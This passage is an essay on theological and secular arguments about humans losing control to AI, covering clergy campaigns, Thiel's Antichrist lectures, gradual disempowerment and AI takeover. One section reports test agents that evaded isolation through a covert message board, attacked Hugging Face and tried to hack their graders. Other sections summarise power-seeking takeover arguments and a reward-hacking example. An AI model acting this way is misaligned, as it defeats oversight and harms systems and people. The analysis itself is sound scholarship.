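On 21 May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They asked him to convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing agency, so that believers, ethicists and others without a commercial motive could advise on what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted companies to quickly develop tools that cure diseases, but not to build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

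Eighteen pastors and faith leaders had signed the letter when Fox News covered it, and the list later grew to 32. The signatories include Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, and Ted Peters, the theologian who bases the image of God on God's promise to humans.

Moore and Rodriguez also told Trump that America must win the AI race. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, notes that the administration understood the race as one against China to build artificial general intelligence. The winner of that race would be the first country to own roughly the kind of machine the ministers don't want. They may have meant a race to build useful tools, but they never say so.

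Their theological reasons are thin. They believe Trump leads by "Divine Providence" and that God has positioned him for "such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther, in which Esther uses her place at the Persian court to save her people. They think creating a superior intelligence raises profound theological questions, but they don't try to answer any. They come closest to a doctrine when they claim that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. Genesis gives this claim some support, since God puts the man to work before the Fall, though many believers picture heaven as a rest. They mention neither dominion nor the image of God, which evangelical leaders had put in the first article of their 2019 statement.

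The second appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, asked for more than the first. Released on 22 October 2025, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures that month, and the total has since passed 71,000. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names three religious figures among the prominent signatories: Moore, his fellow evangelical Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI.

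The statement contains no theology, although the preamble mentions disempowerment and the loss of dignity and control. Moore and Kim each added a comment, and neither mentioned God. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, but didn't explain why they were immoral. The lack of theology is understandable in a document for a broad coalition. The signatories included the actor Stephen Fry, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and a papal adviser, who would probably not all have signed a paragraph about Genesis.

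But the omission matters because the two conditions don't rule out displacement. If voters put a safe, controllable superintelligence in charge of everything, they would meet both conditions and still have given up their rule. Anyone who believes that no vote can amend God's grant would need a third condition, but could reasonably sign anyway, since a ban that might end protects better than no ban.

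A day later in Rome, Moore and Kim signed a joint statement by Jewish and Christian leaders calling for AI to stay under human control. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists two Jewish signatories, Micah Goodman and Rabbi David Bashevkin, alongside the evangelicals.

Some of this campaign may have begun outside churches. Representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter to Trump with journalists, and the institute launched the October statement. It also supports a program to equip pastors, imams and religious educators to deal with AI's risks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). But a different group, the American Security Foundation, hosted the Rome summit, and the clergy had their own worries about work and human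 dignity. Perrigo's description of two groups that share some fears seems fair.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of METR's findings, roughly 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had built on a server for software packages, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI and two outside firms published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

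Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) treats the attack as a warning to both OpenAI and his own company, Anthropic. The agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and had tried to hack the software that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. That would be usurpation, since nobody would have given it that control. He is also alarmed that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors.

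Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI without halting it, and proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the head of OpenAI also wanted a slowdown.

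The warnings soon reached the religious press. Monte (2026) opens *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, a column for Baptist readers, with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned after three years of research at two leading AI companies. Monte urges people to take their time reading Coxon's reason for resigning. In Britain, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* collects the views of five Christian scientists and ministers, who disagree about how worried to be.

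Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, is "a little cynical" about companies that start calling for caution just as their proposed share prices look shaky, after outsiders have urged it for years. He still thinks AI puts a good deal at risk. His suspicion is understandable, but a company's motives for issuing a warning don't determine whether it is true, and the break-in was not good publicity for OpenAI.

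John Wyatt, a research scientist, thinks talk of human extinction is overblown, but he expects AI agents to be capable of catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially when malicious people use them. The agents at Hugging Face did damage without any such person directing them.

David Watts, a biophysicist, goes furthest, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth that rests on a materialist worldview. He argues that robots need electricity, whereas humans survived for millennia without it. He adds that superintelligent robots, having learned human selfishness from the internet, would probably split into factions and destroy each other. The electricity argument is weaker than it sounds, because about a billion people were alive in 1800, and more than eight billion now depend on electricity to pump their water and keep their food cold. Switching off an AI that ran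 the grid would do them terrible harm. A war between superintelligent factions would also endanger the people living among them.

The other two turned to Babel. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, thinks people have used technology since Babel to find security outside God. He distrusts both the companies that promise utopia and the politicians who fear Armageddon. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, sees a similar overreach in AI, but the story gives him hope because it reminds him that God's plans for humanity continue.

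All five were mostly discussing whether AI would destroy people or their systems. A well-behaved AI government would do neither, so their answers leave open whether Christians should accept one. The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026) reports a podcast in which N. T. Wright, the New Testament scholar and former bishop of Durham, took up that question. He said that God charges humans, as bearers of his image, to take responsibility for the world, as Adam and Eve did in the garden. That responsibility starts with prayer and extends to wise leadership. Wright wants to refuse AI that would relieve people of it and "do it all for you".

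Wright is warning against abdication, and his reason holds even if the AI would do the job well. Neither the letter to Trump nor the October statement includes this reason, though Moore and Kim would probably agree with it. Wright doesn't explain how much help people can accept before they have surrendered the responsibility, and deciding that is most of the practical difficulty.

Joseph Mattera argues in *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026) that humans have stewardship over creation but not sovereignty, so no company or AI has the authority to decide whether humanity continues. He finds reassurance in God's intervention at Babel and in Revelation, which ends with Christ victorious rather than with machines ruling over ruins. Mattera accepts that people could cause enormous devastation before that victory. His argument therefore also allows a long period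 of rule by AI, provided that it ends.

### The image that speaks

Other preachers look to an earlier part of Revelation, a first-century book of visions. In chapter 13, a dragon who stands for Satan gives his throne to a beast that rises from the sea, and people all over the world worship the beast. A second beast, with horns like a lamb's, deceives them with signs and tells them to make an image of the first beast. It then gives the image breath, and the image speaks and has everyone who refuses to worship it killed. The second beast also makes people take a mark on the right hand or forehead, without which they can't buy or sell.

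This is probably the closest the Bible comes to describing displacement by AI. People make the image, and it then gives them orders, unlike the serpent or the golem. The Greek word for the image, *eikōn*, is also used in the ancient Greek translation of Genesis 1 for the image of God, so humans made in God's image are making an image of something else and obeying it.

The resemblance is weaker on the question of who rules, because the image serves the beasts and the first beast gets its power from the dragon. An AI that a tyrant used to watch and command his subjects would fit the chapter well, but an AI that ruled on its own would be closer to the beast than to the image. The people's consent is mixed, since they make the image freely, after being deceived, and then must worship it on pain of death.

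In his sermon *The Rise of AI and the Future of the Church*, Hamrick (2025) identifies the first beast as the Antichrist and the second as his propaganda minister. He doesn't say that AI is the image, but he expects a demonic spirit to live in the image because the Greek for "breath" here is *pneuma*, which means "spirit". But *pneuma* is also an ordinary word for breath or wind, so the inference is shaky. Jueckstock, in *Technology and the Christian 6*, takes AI to be the modern form of the beast and its speaking image, but thinks AI lacks the breath of life. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter, in which the image receives breath before it speaks.

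Many scholars think the chapter is about Roman emperor worship, partly because the Hebrew letters of "Nero Caesar" add up to 666, the number of the beast. On their reading, the beast is an empire, its image is a statue, and the chapter doesn't predict any particular technology. Preachers could still apply it to AI as a pattern in which a state demands worship and controls who may trade.

Hamrick recommends less screen time, more Bible reading and counsel from godly friends, and he tells his congregation that Christians will no longer be on earth when the mark arrives. People who expect to be gone before the worst of it have less reason to lobby a president. But Clay, whose denomination also teaches that Christ will take believers away, signed the letter to Trump.

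### Thiel's case against the campaigners

Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. He discussed political theology on the podcast Conversations with Tyler in February 2024. In September 2025, he gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, hosted by the ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry. The lectures were private, but recordings leaked. According to Fortune (2026), he later co-wrote an essay for First Things, repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, and then co-wrote a second, more pointed essay for the same journal.

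Thiel's argument starts from people's fear that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI will destroy the world. One country can't remove such a danger by regulating itself, because another can carry on, so frightened people will want an authority that covers every country. That authority would have to know what every laboratory was doing and be able to stop it, and nobody would be outside it to resist. He thinks the Antichrist will come to power by promising safety on these terms, and that people are too worried about catastrophe to notice.

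Thiel suggests that the Antichrist, who might have looked like a mad scientist in earlier centuries, would now look like someone who wants to stop science. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) summarizes the Washington Post's report on recordings of the lectures, in which Thiel gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg as an example and called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He also thinks that a society without growth will fight over what it has, and that AI is nearly the only source of growth in sight, so slowing it down would itself be dangerous.

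The word "Antichrist" appears in the Bible only in the letters of John, but Christians have long connected him with the beast of Revelation, whose authority over every tribe, people, language and nation (13:7) corresponds to Thiel's one-world state. In 2 Thessalonians 2, a "man of lawlessness" sits in God's temple and claims to be God once something that restrains him, in Greek the *katechon*, is out of the way. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, believed that an empire could fill this restraining role, and Onishi (2025), in *Brad Unfiltered*, lists Schmitt among Thiel's influences. Thiel takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from 1 Thessalonians 5:3.

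A Hoover Institution interview covers Thiel's debts to Cardinal Newman and to stories by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both stories a brilliant man becomes ruler of the world by bringing peace, but it is never quite clear why everyone gives in to him. Fear of a technological catastrophe explains this better than anything in either story.

Thiel's Antichrist is human, so his prophecy doesn't describe rule by AI. In it, the danger of AI persuades people to give up power to a world government that offers to keep them safe. They might give up power to a machine for much the same reason.

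The political part of this argument deserves an answer, because a lasting worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors with access to every large data center and a way to deal with any country that refused to admit them. The October statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition. Leo XIV's call in *Magnifica Humanitas* for politics capable of slowing things down raises a similar question. But an inspection body can have far less power than a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has inspected nuclear sites for over sixty years without governing any country. Amodei's third step is for governments to coordinate, though he doubts how far they can.

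### Thiel's interests and his critics

Thiel stands to lose money if governments slow AI down. He has a stake in Palantir, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, has invested in OpenAI. This financial interest is a reason to examine his argument closely, but not to dismiss it. Merrifield suspects that the other side is self-interested too.

Palantir is a more awkward problem for Thiel, who fears a surveillance state but has grown rich from a company that sells states the tools for one. A ruler who wanted to approve every purchase on earth, as in Revelation 13, would need software that could combine and search enormous amounts of personal data. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) finds the lectures surprisingly libertarian for the co-founder of a surveillance company.

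One of Thiel's defenders, Lonsdale, argues in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that old models can help people think about new problems. Lonsdale has known Thiel for almost twenty-five years as a friend and colleague, and concedes that most investors who took up this subject would sound wacky.

Theologians have responded to Thiel less than he might have hoped. Fortune mentions institutional pushback in Rome. Wright, who has met Thiel, recalled that Thiel's Oxford lecture on the Antichrist interested British Christians much less than Americans. He called the Antichrist's identity "a very American question" and associated it with dispensationalism, a school of interpretation known for detailed timetables of the last days. That may be true of Thiel's audience, but Newman and Benson, who were English, and Solovyov, who was Russian, also wrote about the Antichrist. Wright's remark also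 doesn't address the claim that fear could produce a tyranny.

Wright takes comfort about AI from the Cold War, when people feared nuclear annihilation and the great powers agreed to prevent it. Thiel could reply that this kind of fear and agreement is how the Antichrist begins his rise. Wright could answer that the agreements more or less held and did not produce an Antichrist.

The biblical text is a bigger problem for Thiel's argument. In 1 Thessalonians 5:3, sudden destruction comes upon people while they are saying "peace and safety." Paul attributes the words to complacent people, not to a tyrant, so the verse would work at least as well against an investor who assured the public that AI was nothing to fear.

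John is the only biblical author who uses the word "antichrist," and his letters don't support Thiel's phrase "legionnaires of the Antichrist" either. John writes that many antichrists have already come (1 John 2:18), and he identifies them by their denial that Jesus is the Christ who came in the flesh. Moore, Kim and Benanti would easily pass this test, even if Thiel thinks they are wrong about regulation.

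### What believers think

Church leaders on both sides speak confidently about the dangers Christians should worry about, but there is little polling on what Christians actually fear. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the October statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent supported robust regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent who support the current, unregulated pace of development, which may count people with no opinion as opponents.

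Hardin's figures don't separate Christians from other respondents. But about six in ten American adults call themselves Christian, so even if every non-Christian was among the 64 percent who agreed, about four in ten Christians must have agreed too. The true share is probably much higher.

The Christian pollster Barna reported on AI and faith in November 2026, and The Patriot Post's *Who Will Write the Theology of the AI Age?* (2026) relays its results. About a third of practicing Christians had used AI in the past month for spiritual guidance or questions about the Bible. Asked how AI should speak about faith, 26 percent chose a warm pastor and 18 percent an understanding friend. Forty-eight percent would trust AI with their spiritual growth. Some of them may also want a ban on superintelligence, since people can value AI's spiritual advice without wanting it to govern them.

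## What theology adds to secular arguments about losing control

Most people who warn that humans could lose control to AI never mention God, but many of them reach conclusions that a bishop could accept. Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* describes a worry that believers share with scientists and ethicists who "fear the eclipse of human agency". It isn't obvious why anyone needs the theology if both groups already want humans to stay in charge.

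### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also look after people because they depend on them. An employer has to pay its accountants, and a government that wants taxes and soldiers needs a population that can earn money and is willing to fight. If AI did the same work for less, that dependence would end, and people would have only their votes and purchases to protect them.

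Most people get their income from wages, and with it their influence over what firms produce. Without wages they would have much less influence. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative* disempowerment when people matter less and less to an economy that AI runs, even though they may live better than ever, and *absolute* disempowerment when people can no longer secure even what they need to live.

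So far, culture has depended on people to carry it, so beliefs that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out. That limit disappears if AI systems can produce ideas, pass them on and act on them. In politics, even a dictator depends on soldiers and clerks who might disobey. A government with AI police, AI officials and tax revenue from data centers could ignore its citizens without risking a strike or a mutiny.

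Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. A woman who has lost her job to AI could ask the government for help, but the government no longer depends on her taxes, and the companies that fund it want cheap AI. She could organize a protest, but the neighbors she needs to persuade get their opinions from AI that those companies sell. None of this requires an AI to want power. A firm may replace its accountants just to cut costs, and it may go bankrupt if it keeps them while its competitors switch to AI.

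Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence humans still have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's ability to steer their institutions.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, likes the point about culture but doubts that *all* humans would lose power. He argues that even though wages may vanish, people would still own the data centers and collect the profits, and they could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble. He expects power to end up with a few owners and officials. He guesses that every human losing power after engineers solve alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If he is right, most people have more to fear from the owners whom Leo XIV criticizes than from every human losing power.

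In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's co-authors replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not save the people they represent. For example, several small states in an arms race could each send an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might race to make irreversible commitments while the weaker states refuse any deal that could leave them powerless later. The co-author isn't certain, and thinks the dispute depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter at once.

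*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) also objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include every feedback that speeds up the loss of human control and none that slows it down. People notice what is happening to them and organize against it, so a society that drifts into irrelevance without a fight would be historically unusual. Customers who believe a bank is failing will withdraw their money and make it fail, and the belief that AI is about to take over could similarly cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, before any AI was able to rule. The church campaigns against superintelligence are a small example of such a reaction, though his argument doesn't show that the resistance would win.

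Evidence is scarce on both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it "highly speculative" that individual losses of autonomy could add up to effects on a whole society, and says researchers have no method for detecting such effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects humans to compete with people working with AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. The first people to lose out would then see other humans getting ahead, which may be one reason they wouldn't recognize the problem.

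### When an AI takes control for itself

An older secular argument concerns an AI that seizes power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead an AI safety institute in California, published a popular version in September 2025. They think developers grow AI systems more than they build them, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), and Leo XIV later wrote the same. Training selects for behavior and shapes motives only indirectly.

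Their analogy is the human taste for sugar. Humans evolved to enjoy sweetness because it led them to energy-rich food, but they later invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no nutritional value. An AI trained to please people could likewise end up with a different goal that pleasing people happened to satisfy, and with enough power it would pursue that goal directly. It could harm people without hating them, just as humans cut down the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, even though most humans wish orangutans well.

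Theologians could find more in the orangutan example than Yudkowsky and Soares intended. Genesis puts orangutans under human care, and on Middleton's reading, humans who destroy their habitat violate the duties of an office. In the takeover argument, people imagine an AI ruling them as badly as they have ruled other creatures.

Lawfare finds the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The thesis does not depend on machine consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that an AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. Even if Leo XIV is right that AI has no inner life, that would not reduce the danger.

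The most careful criticism is Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which responds to a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070, companies will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He says aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. He then argues that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that this loss will be a catastrophe.

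Thorstad questions the steps about alignment and power. Power is useful for almost any goal, but an agent won't necessarily pursue it regardless of the consequences. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the argument have to show that a wide range of agents would care so little about everything else that they would disempower all of humanity.

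He grants that training often goes wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer sooner, it refused and explained why.

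This last piece of evidence is weak because a model can describe good conduct without practicing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could probably have explained why breaking in was wrong. Thorstad's logical point still holds, since a break-in during a test is very far from ruling the world. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) replies to such skeptics that an agent would probably gain enough from massive power to prefer it to a moderate amount. Thorstad has moral reasons to settle for a salary rather than seek massive power, but a badly misaligned AI might not. The disagreement is about how bad misalignment is likely to get.

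### The cases side by side

The table compares the two secular arguments with the main religious ones. "Seizure" means someone or something takes control, and "gradual loss" means humans lose control in steps.

| Case | Who rules | Do humans consent? | Does anyone intend it? | What humans lose | Remedy | Seizure or gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | A misaligned AI | No | The AI, without malice | Control, probably their lives | Don't build it | Seizure |
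| Gradual disempowerment | AI-run institutions | To the steps, not the outcome | No | Influence over economy, culture and state | Measure and protect human influence | Gradual loss |
| The serpent in Eden | Satan, or nobody | Yes, after deceit | Satan, if he was speaking | Eden, and easy rule over animals | Test advice against God's word | Seizure if Satan, otherwise neither |
| Babel, in Leo XIV's reading | The owners of technology | Mostly not | The owners want power | A common life and political choice | Shared work and limits on companies | Both |
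| The golem | Nobody | No | No | Safety, for a while | Timely shutdown | A brief loss of control |
| Technique, in Ellul | A system nobody governs | Mostly willingly | No | Freedom | Non-power | Gradual loss |
| The powers | Institutions beyond their makers' control | Partly | Seldom | Authority over their own work | Resistance or reform | Gradual loss |
| The Qur'anic trust | An AI that humans let decide | Yes | Those who delegate | An office they answer for | Keep a responsible human in charge | Gradual loss |
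| Way of the Future | An AI expected to be wise | Its supporters do | Yes | The choice of ruler | None, since they welcome it | Planned handover |
| Thiel's Antichrist | A human world government | Yes, out of fear | The Antichrist | Freedom and growth | Resist global controls | Seizure with consent |

In most of the religious cases, at least some humans consent to what happens, although the popular image of AI rebellion comes from the golem and the fallen angels. Consent is common partly because traditions concerned with human fault tend to favor stories in which humans cooperate.

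Usurpation also differs slightly from seizure, because a usurper claims a right to rule. The AI in the takeover argument does nothing worse to humans than humans do to orangutans, and nobody accuses it of claiming such a right. pastormiles finds a usurper in Isaiah 14, where a speaker boasts five times of what "I will" do, and reads the speech as Lucifer's plan to take the authority that God delegated to humans. But Isaiah addresses the passage to the king of Babylon, so it fits a human owner of AI at least as well as an AI.

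*Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarizes a more useful secular classification by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI could *dominate* people by exercising power over them, *incapacitate* them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or *disenfranchise* them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised even if they were comfortable and nobody bullied them. Anyone who judges governments by results will find this the hardest case in which to decide whether people have been wronged.

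### A good ruler that nobody can dismiss

Suppose an AI governs the world. Nobody goes hungry, malaria is gone, and nearly everyone reports being content in a confidential survey. The AI has restored the swimming pool in the city that once bought budgeting software, because it noticed how much people missed it. Anyone may complain, and the AI usually reverses its decision when the complaint is a good one. But everyone knows that no election, strike or switch could remove it.

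Sienicki and Sienicki would count these people, however numerous and prosperous, as permanently disempowered if they had lost meaningful influence and had no realistic way to regain it. But they add that assessing influence requires moral judgments about which forms of it matter and whose interests it represents. Their analysis can identify permanent disempowerment without settling how bad it is.

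People who hold a *welfare* view judge an arrangement by how well people's lives go, so they would say the city is better off. Davidson comes close to this view when he writes that refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be "a grave mistake", since humans are selfish and often incompetent. Someone with a welfare view can still object that the missing switch is a risk. If the AI had a one in a thousand chance each year of going badly wrong, it would have about a 39 percent chance of doing so within five hundred years. This objection no longer applies if the AI will govern well forever. Whether another objection remains depends on what counts as welfare, since some philosophers would include running one's own affairs and others would count only how people feel.

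The opposite conclusion follows from the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom as *non-domination*, which holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. A horse whose rider lets it wander isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, describes how the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this view to AI. A friendly superintelligence would leave people alone only because it wanted to. Citizens can ultimately check a government because they can overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. The residents swim only because the AI lets them, so on this view they are not free.

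Luck tests the argument by putting God in the AI's place. God is more powerful than any AI, no one can remove him, and no one meets him as an equal. His goodness doesn't make people free, because Sparrow holds that people with a kind master are still unfree. If the argument works, people who value freedom should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks that anyone who hopes God does exist must reject one of the premises, and suggests rejecting the idea that people should want to be as free as possible.

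In Luck's example, a friendly AI gives humans so much luxury that they become decadent and decide to attack any alien civilization that might threaten their comfort. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them attack, but an AI that could act against those interests would stop them. Luck prefers the second AI even though it dominates people. He compares it to a parent and concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", which allows a ruler to interfere only when it is right to do so. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be such a ruler.

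Believers have another reply, which Luck doesn't explore. God has a right to rule, they can say, because he made the world and everyone in it, whereas the AI has only the ability. Luck considers what a ruler would do with its power but not how it got that power, so his argument applies equally to God, a friendly AI and a benevolent alien civilization. A believer who appeals to creation can distinguish God from the other two even if all three would govern in the same way.

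The theological arguments disagree about the city, and believing in God doesn't settle the case unless someone also believes that God gave humans the job of ruling. If God gave humans an office they can't transfer, as the 2019 evangelical statement suggests and the argument from the Qur'anic trust holds, the AI's government is unlawful however happy the residents are, though those born under it may be innocent. On Leo XIV's account of AI, the office would be empty, because the AI has no conscience with which to answer to God. Aquinas might approve if the AI was good as well as wise. Tlili and Peters base a person's standing on worship or on God's promise, so in their view the residents may still have what matters most to God. Dorobantu would still object out of concern for the residents' freedom.

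Suppose instead that the residents can dismiss the AI by a simple vote at any time and have kept up the skills to govern without it, but have not held a vote for eighty years. On the welfare view, this makes little difference. On the non-domination view, the residents are now free, because the AI governs only as long as they let it. But N. T. Wright's objection to AI that does everything for people still applies in full, because the residents have a duty to look after the world and are leaving it to something else. A follower of Aristotle might agree that people who never take part in government miss part of a good life, but would call that a loss to them rather than a failure in a duty to God.

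### Does any of this need God?

Legitimacy is the least original of theology's contributions, since Pettit and most theories of consent already explain why a good ruler can be illegitimate. Theology adds the claim that no human decision can amend the arrangement. A secular thinker could partly support this claim by appealing to the rights of future generations, whom no present vote can bind, but could not conclude that a unanimous vote would be void even if every generation repeated it.

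A secular critic might reply that the reference to God adds nothing to the argument, and could adapt a question from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. If God had a good reason to put humans in charge, philosophers can cite that reason without mentioning him. If he didn't, the choice was arbitrary and nobody has to respect it.

But if a woman leaves her house to one nephew, he owns it even if another would have looked after it better. His right comes from her decision, whatever her reasons were. If the earth was God's gift to humans, their claim to it could survive the arrival of a better manager in the same way. This answers the critic if there was a giver, but the critic doubts that there was.

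Theology has more to offer on human complicity. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Krook predicts that people will outsource more decisions as AI gets smarter, until they must choose between deciding for themselves with worse results and submitting to the machine "as something of a slave". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process among companies and armies. Those who don't rely on AI fall behind, people lose the skills needed to take back command, and eventually nobody can remove AI from essential services without risking collapse. Because each step is reasonable for the person taking it, these accounts explain the surrender well but also excuse everyone involved.

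The theologians don't accept the excuse. They ask what people wanted that made the surrender attractive, and their answers include Cain's desire for security and a council's desire for a budget no one could dispute. Wiener saw much the same thing in the gadget worshiper without much help from theology, so the insight isn't exclusively religious, but it is missing from accounts that explain the surrender by competition alone. It also matters in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people may delegate to AI because it is convenient, so measures that make them work without it go against their own incentives. For example, a law that requires a city to keep its finance office probably won't last long if the council still hates doing budgets.

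Blame can also fall on the wrong people. A small firm that would have gone bankrupt without AI has less to repent of than a government that could have set rules for the whole industry and chose not to, and the secular accounts of competition make it easier to distinguish the two.

The limit on rule by talent is more distinctive. Davidson compares leaving decisions to humans, once AI is more competent, with letting a ten-year-old make them. Secular thinkers can answer experts who want power with the philosopher David Estlund's question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" But defenders of democracy usually argue for an equal say among adults of roughly similar ability, and almost everyone accepts that adults may overrule a child. If AI surpassed adults by as much as adults surpass children, those arguments would be harder to defend.

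Believers can answer from Psalm 8 and Qur'an 2:30, where the role God gives humans doesn't depend on their being more intelligent than the angels. But that answer wouldn't persuade Davidson, who would ask why angels are relevant.

### What the theology costs

The philosopher Richard Rorty complained in a 1994 essay that religion is a "conversation-stopper", and wanted people to leave God out of arguments about public policy. Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religion, replied that believers can state their real reasons and continue the conversation by examining other people's premises and letting others examine theirs. Stout's view is more convincing, since a coalition against superintelligence is stronger if its members know why the others joined. But a government that banned an AI system because of Genesis would owe an explanation to citizens who don't accept Genesis.

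Theology also has no account of how displacement would happen or how likely it is. When church writers need one, they borrow it from secular writers. The Seventh-day Adventist Church's *God, Humanity and AI* warns that people will "continue gradually to cede control to machines", which could have come from Kulveit and colleagues. Critics can test a secular argument step by step, as Thorstad does with Carlsmith's, or put rough odds on it, as Davidson does. They can't do either with the story of the Tower of Babel. A doctrine about who ought to rule doesn't have to predict who will, but a church deciding whether to spend its money on AI safety or on a food bank needs to know how likely displacement is.

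Trust in God's providence may make the danger seem less urgent. *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine* tells Christians that they will "always have a leg up on any superintelligence", because knowledge begins with the fear of the Lord. That may be true of wisdom, but a superintelligence that controlled the banks could still cut wise people off from their money. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organization, recommends "neither panic nor utopianism", which is sensible unless the danger warrants alarm. Luck also cites a study by Karataş and Cutright, who found that thinking about God makes people more willing to accept AI. But Moore and Rodriguez believe firmly in providence and still wrote to the president, so faith evidently doesn't prevent urgency, though it may reduce it in people who already want a reason not to worry.

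The most serious problem with appealing to Genesis is how it has been used in the past. In 1629 John Winthrop, soon to be governor of the Massachusetts colony, listed reasons for settling in New England. He quoted God's command to fill the earth and subdue it, and argued that the native peoples had no full claim to land they hadn't enclosed or improved. This turned the verse about human rule into a case for giving land to whoever would use it most productively. An AI could use the earth more productively than any colonist, so anyone who cites Genesis against rule by the most capable has to reject Winthrop's reading first. Middleton's point that humans share the office of ruling the earth, with no right to rule one another, is a good basis for doing so.

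People could also appeal to dominion to justify mistreating AI. The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* says there is currently no moral difference between deleting an AI and deleting old videos. It expects this to change if people create artificial life, or even a convincing imitation of it, and asks how it could be wrong to do whatever we want with something we have made. Believers who say God has the right to rule us because he made us need a careful answer, since humans will have made the AI. If making something gives its maker an unlimited right over it, people may treat a conscious AI as cruelly as they like. Otherwise, God's right to rule humans must rest on more than having created them.
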